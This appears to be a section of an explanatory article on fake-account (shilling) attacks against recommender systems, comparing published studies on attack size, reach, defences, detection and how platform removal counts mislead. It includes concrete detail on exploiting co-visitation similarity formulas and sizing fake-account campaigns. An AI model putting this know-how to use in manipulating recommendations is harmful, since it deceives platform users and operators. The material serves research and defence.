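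Xie and colleagues tested both methods on MovieLens 1M, along with PCA, an older technique that detects and removes fake accounts. The table gives the hit ratio for top-ten lists when the platform used LightGCN.

| Attack | No defence | PCA | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevAdv | 1.86% | 1.84% | 1.70% | 1.67% |
| RevAdv with SharpAP | 2.59% | 2.41% | 2.53% | 2.16% |

PamaCF was the most effective of the three, but it lowered the hit ratio by only 10% for the first attack and 17% for the second. It removed a somewhat larger share of each attack's own effect, because some users would have seen the target films anyway. Even so, the stronger attack reached more people against PamaCF than the weaker one did against no defence. Xie and colleagues did not design SharpAP to defeat PamaCF, so an attack designed for that might do even better.

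## How realistic the assumed numbers of fake accounts are

Xie and colleagues added 60 fake accounts to MovieLens 1M, equal to 1% of its users. On a platform with a million users, 1% would be 10,000 accounts, which an attacker would struggle to create and manage. Some attacks need far fewer. With ten fake accounts, *IndirectAD* had an effect on a public dataset, but it reached only about a dozen people. A 2017 study also used ten fake accounts to change what eBay recommended, but those accounts could visit the same products repeatedly.

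### From percentages to accounts

| Users | 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,040 (MovieLens 1M) | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| 21,965 (Amazon books, as used for *IndirectAD*) | 220 | 22 | 11 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 100 million | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |

One person can run three accounts by hand, but Mao and colleagues doubt that an attacker could control 1% of the accounts on a large platform, because many sites limit registrations from one device or internet address and managing thousands of accounts takes money and labour. These obstacles grow with the number of accounts, so an attack that is easy on MovieLens 1M may be impractical at the same percentage on a larger platform.

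The percentage is also a poor guide to an attack's effect, which depends more on how many genuine users have interacted with the target item. In the earlier matrix-factorisation example, six fake accounts raised the factor of an item with four genuine ratings from 1.6 to 3.45. With 400 genuine ratings and 600 fake accounts, the factor would rise from 2.00 to 3.80, so the same proportions work about as well on a larger scale. But a large platform also has many items with only four ratings, and six accounts can move the factor of such an item whether they are 0.1% of 6,000 users or 0.0001% of 6 million.

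Moving the target item's factor doesn't guarantee the item a place in any user's recommendations. Large platforms tend to have more items competing for the same twenty places, so the target may need a higher predicted rating than it would on a small platform. A result from a small dataset can therefore overstate or understate the share of fake accounts an attacker would need on a large platform.

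### A dozen readers for ten accounts

*IndirectAD* is the best-known argument for taking very small percentages of fake accounts seriously. Its attack links the target to an item that is easier to promote. Mao and colleagues tested it on Amazon books, Amazon art and craft supplies, games from the online store Steam, and MovieLens 1M. They attacked WRMF and two neural recommenders, ItemAE and Mult-VAE, and compared the results with those of the attack by Tang and colleagues. The table gives the hit ratio for top-20 lists within the intended audience when the platform used WRMF.

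| Dataset | Fake accounts | No attack | Tang and colleagues | *IndirectAD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, 0.1% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.1429% |
| Books, 0.05% | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.3810% |
| Arts, 0.1% | 9 | 0.0110% | 0.0127% | 0.7340% |
| Arts, 0.05% | 4 | 0.0127% | 0.0127% | 0.0285% |
| Steam, 0.1% | 15 | 0% | 0.1181% | 0.8264% |
| Steam, 0.05% | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.8264% |
| MovieLens 1M, 0.1% | 3 | 5.3571% | 5.5672% | 6.5126% |
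| MovieLens 1M, 0.05% | 1 | 5.8224% | 5.3571% | 6.1975% |

Mao and colleagues calculated the number of fake accounts as a percentage of half of each dataset's users, but tested the attack on a recommender trained on all of them. The fake accounts therefore made up only about half the stated percentage of users. On the book data, ten accounts were 0.046% of all users, so the attack is slightly more impressive than the stated percentage suggests.

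Its reach was still small. The two hit ratios for books correspond to 12 and 4 people in an audience of 1,050, so ten fake accounts showed the book to about a dozen readers. If the same proportions held on a platform with a million users, about 455 accounts would reach 546 people in the intended audience. That would be a poor return for someone selling a cheap paperback, but it might be enough for a fraudster who needs only a few victims.

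This audience was also favourable because its members had similar histories. With a randomly chosen audience, *IndirectAD* put the book into the lists of one person in 250 at 0.1% and one in 8,500 at 0.05%. Even among similar users, the book stayed near the bottom of the catalogue for most people. In one test with a hit ratio of 0.95%, its average position was 19,670th out of 20,679.

The older attack sometimes worked too. In a later test on the same book data, with WRMF and a random audience, it reached 0.31% at the 0.1% level, compared with 0.74% for *IndirectAD*. At the 0.05% level, it reached 0.15% and *IndirectAD* reached 0.19%, a gap smaller than the variation Mao and colleagues report for *IndirectAD*. A version that put the linked pair into only 70% of the fake profiles did better, at 0.27%. *IndirectAD* clearly beats the older attack at 0.1%, but the evidence at 0.05% is mixed.

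On MovieLens 1M, some of the gains may be due to chance. The two WRMF runs without an attack differed by 0.47 percentage points, while the single fake account added only 0.38. The gain of 1.16 points from three accounts is more convincing. With Mult-VAE, both gains were smaller than the difference between the two runs without an attack.

Mao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that their attack would work on a commercial platform. They say they did not test an "end-to-end deployment against all anti-abuse mechanisms", such as bot detection, checks on the timing of activity, and searches for networks of fraudulent accounts.

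### When 5% was not enough

Aiolli, Conti and colleagues found that an attack can fail even with many fake accounts. In *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, they simulated an attacker who knows only what a program can collect from a site's public pages. They used seven public datasets, not live websites, and let the program visit at most 0.5% of the user and item pages. The attacker then added fake accounts equal in number to 5% of users, and each account rated 5% of the items.

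On the largest datasets, every attack based on the collected data failed. One of them, the film ratings that Netflix released for a public competition, has 480,188 users and 17,770 films. Fake accounts equal to 5% of users would mean about 24,000 accounts with almost 900 ratings each, or about 21 million false ratings. Limited knowledge may have contributed to the failure, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because the simplest attack rates random items and needs hardly any knowledge.

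The number of users does not explain the results either. Nearly all the attacks worked on FilmTrust, a film site with 1,507 users, but none worked on BookCrossing, a book site with 1,891. The main difference is that BookCrossing had more than eight times as many items and far fewer ratings per item. On the three smallest datasets, the attacks typically raised the target's average rating by about one point, but outside FilmTrust this was usually too little to get the target into people's top ten.

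Aiolli and colleagues tested only rule-based attacks on one kind of recommender, which bases its predictions on the 40 most similar users or items. So their results don't contradict *IndirectAD*, whose attacker optimises the fake profiles and has half of the users' data. The results do show that an attack can fail for reasons other than too few fake accounts.

### Ten accounts on eBay

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on working websites. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), Yang, Gong and Cai attacked YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn for three weeks. They targeted the lists that these sites show beside an item, such as "People who viewed this also viewed". A site can build such a list by counting how often people visit two items in the same browser session. YouTube had published this formula for the similarity of videos i and j:

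s_ij = w_ij / (w_i · w_j),

where w_ij is the number of sessions that included both videos, and w_i and w_j are their total views.

The formula favours obscure videos. Suppose a video has a place beside video i because it has 2,000 views, 20 of them in sessions with i. The view count of i is the same for every candidate, so what matters is 20/2,000, or 0.010. A target with only 500 views needs just six joint sessions to beat this, since 6/500 is 0.012. An attacker who produces nearly all of the target's 500 views could thus place it beside about 80 such videos. (These numbers are invented. YouTube also excluded videos with very few views.)

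On YouTube, Yang and colleagues used one computer to generate about 2,400 joint visits every twelve hours, or about 100,000 in three weeks. On average, each of the 20 videos they promoted appeared beside more than 200 others, which had over 600,000 views in total. That total overstates the attack's reach because it includes views from before the attack.

The other sites required few accounts. eBay gave much more weight to registered users than to anonymous visitors, so the researchers opened ten accounts there. Their attack worked, though on a smaller share of the chosen products than on YouTube. On Yelp, they used several fake accounts and got each target restaurant into the lists of more than 20 others. LinkedIn asked for so much personal information that they used five real people's accounts instead. With these, they added each target profile to about 15 more lists.

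Ten accounts are a negligible share of eBay's users, far below the 0.05% in Mao and colleagues' tests. The shares differ because of how many times one account can link two items. In most benchmark experiments, a fake account can do so only once, because the matrix has one cell for each user and item. On the live sites, the researchers' program could visit the same pair repeatedly. Yang and colleagues suggest limiting how many joint visits each registered user can contribute to a pair. An attacker would then need many accounts, and the share of fake accounts would become a useful measure of the attack's size.

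Purchases are harder to fake than views. For products that sold more than about five times in a certain period, Amazon replaced the list based on views with one based on purchases. Yang and colleagues did not attack the purchase-based list, because they would have had to buy the products. Their results also exclude products whose lists had switched, so their Amazon figures apply mainly to slow sellers.

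It is unclear how much of this would still work. The researchers did not know whether the attack would succeed against the deep-learning recommender YouTube was introducing for personal recommendations. When Zhang and colleagues later tried repeated anonymous visits, they linked few pairs for all users on YouTube and none on Yelp. The sites may have improved their defences, but the two studies also chose their pairs differently, so the drop is not reliable evidence of better defences.

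### Why removal counts don't settle the question

Platforms sometimes publish how many fake accounts or fake reviews they have removed. An attacker can use only the accounts that the platform has missed, and the number removed does not reveal how many those are. If the platform removed R accounts and caught a share d of all fakes, then

accounts missed = R · (1 − d) / d.

The number of fake accounts a platform removes doesn't show how many it missed. Suppose a platform reports removing a million. If that was 99% of all its fakes, it missed about 10,000. If it was 90%, it missed about 111,000, and if it was half, it missed another million. A rise in removals can mean either that the platform is catching more fakes or that people are creating more.

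Counts of removed fake accounts also don't show what the accounts were for. A platform may have stopped some at registration, before they could rate or click on anything. Others may have sent spam or scams without trying to influence recommendations. Estimating the number of fake accounts from counts of fake reviews is even harder, because one account can post many reviews and some fake reviews come from real customers who were paid to write them.

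An operator could check a random sample of the remaining accounts, but a share as low as 0.05% is hard to measure this way, even if every check is correct. At that share, a sample of 10,000 accounts would contain five fakes on average. If the operator found five, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 0.016% to 0.12%. On a platform with a million users, that is about 160 to 1,170 fake accounts, a range that includes both of Mao and colleagues' attack sizes.

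An estimate that fewer than 1% of accounts are fake would still allow for up to 10,000 fake accounts on the same platform, twenty times as many as an attack at 0.05% needs. However, one attacker would have to control enough of them and use them for the same target.

### New accounts and later stages of ranking

Most benchmark experiments add all the fake rows at once, train the recommender and count how often it recommends the target item. The rating matrix doesn't include the dates when accounts were opened, so new accounts can't be told apart from old ones. A platform has these dates and can compare the fake accounts with other new accounts instead of with all users. If a platform with a million users gains 500 genuine accounts a day, 500 fake accounts opened in one week make up only 0.05% of all accounts but one in eight of that week's new ones.

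The attacker could spread the registrations over a year, but the data used to plan the attack would become outdated in that time. The accounts also need believable histories. In the MovieLens data that Mao and colleagues used, the average user had 132 interactions, compared with eight in the book data. An account with eight purchases in its first week may look normal, but one with 132 film ratings in that time is more suspicious, unless the site asks new members to rate a lot of films.

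Timing could also reveal what the accounts are promoting. Yang and colleagues note that it would be a warning sign if people suddenly started visiting an unpopular item together with certain other items. They could not test a detector for this because they had no access to the sites' timing data. Mao and colleagues recommend watching for sudden changes in how often two items occur together, which would target the link between items that *IndirectAD* relies on.

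Users may also never see an item that reaches one model's top 20. Yang and colleagues describe how YouTube's earlier system collected candidates from the lists attached to the videos a person had watched, then chose among them, partly to keep the recommendations varied. A promoted video could therefore become a candidate and still not appear. On Yelp, some restaurants kept their places whatever the researchers did, perhaps because they had paid for them.

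Zhang and colleagues tried to find out what such sites take into account by training classifiers to predict whether a site would recommend one item beside another. The best predictor on all four sites was how many recommendations the two items already had in common. On YouTube, having the same publisher also helped predict a recommendation, and a fake account cannot change an item's publisher. But the classifiers only had to distinguish recommended pairs from random ones, which is easy, and a site may not use the features that predict its recommendations.

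### When genuine users click on the promoted item

A successful attack can lead genuine users to change their own data. In the toy shop, one fake row linked the tent and the lamp, and the shop then showed the lamp to Ana. Suppose she buys it, likes it and rates it 5. Her blank cell for the lamp now contains a 5, a change the attacker may not make under the add-only definition. If the operator then deletes the fake account, Dev's predicted rating for the lamp is 4.2, slightly higher than the 4.1 with the fake account in place, and the shop continues to show him the lamp.

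How long the effect lasts depends on how many people respond. In the earlier click-based example, 100 people had used item A, four had used the target T, and 20 fake accounts raised the similarity of the two items from 0 to 0.373. Suppose the platform then shows T to all 100 users of A before it deletes the fake accounts.

| Users of A who click on T | Similarity after the fake accounts are gone |
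|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.41 |

If 20 people click, the link becomes stronger than the fake accounts alone made it, but if only two do, most of its strength disappears when the fake accounts are removed.

By the same reasoning, genuine ratings may strengthen an attack after retraining if its initial effect is large, but an attack with a small effect has to rely on its fake accounts. In the Yelp test by Fang and colleagues, 58 fake accounts put the target into the recommendation lists of about 2,600 genuine users. If 2% of those users visited and rated it, they would add 52 genuine ratings, nearly as many as the fake accounts had given it. At that rate, the twelve readers whom *IndirectAD* reached on the book data would probably add none.

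Some recommenders also learn from what people ignore. If the Yelp system recorded each unused recommendation as a mild sign of dislike, it would gain about 2,550 such signs along with the 52 ratings, and retraining could push the target back down. The outcome would depend on how much weight the system gives each signal and whether people like the item once they see it.

Neither of these benchmark studies retrains the recommender on simulated users' responses to its recommendations. Mao and colleagues included users whom the attacker had not seen, partly to represent data the platform gained after the attacker collected theirs. But those users' choices were already recorded in the dataset, so the attack could not have influenced them.

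In the three-week experiment by Yang and colleagues, the sites updated their lists one or two days after the fake visits, so real visitors could have followed the planted recommendations for most of that time. Some of them may have strengthened the links, but the published counts do not separate their visits from the researchers' own. Such visits would also complicate cleanup on a real platform, because an operator can delete the fake accounts but has no obvious reason to delete a click that a genuine user chose to make.
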